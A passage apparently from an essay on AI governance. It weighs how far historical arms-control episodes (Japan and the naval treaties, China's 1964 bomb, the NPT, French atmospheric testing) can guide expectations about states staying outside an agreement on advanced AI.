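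Japan's case also gives some reason to take an outsider's silence seriously, particularly when the outsider has just left an agreement and refuses a specific assurance. It doesn't show that silence usually means a build-up, because the three naval powers asked only one state about one kind of ship and happened to be right.

The American response to China's bomb is a poor guide to how states would react to a rival close to advanced AI. In 1964 the United States could let China test and still remain far stronger for many years. Whether an AI leader could do the same depends on how decisive a small lead is, which we can't learn from the nuclear record. Rivals also didn't expect any of the four outsiders' programmes to cause a worldwide catastrophe by accident. Fallout from French and Chinese tests harmed people in other countries, but members could survive it without leaving the treaty.

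The NPT results apply only partly to AI. They are some evidence that joining an agreement with inspections changes a state's behavior. But most NPT members were never close to building a bomb, whereas the states that matter most for AI are already building it.

As with the missile gap and Sputnik, these cases give little evidence of how much safety a state outside an agreement gives up. France comes closest, because it returned to atmospheric testing, a more dangerous method, while its rivals were avoiding it. But the loss of a test site explains that choice at least as well as competition does.
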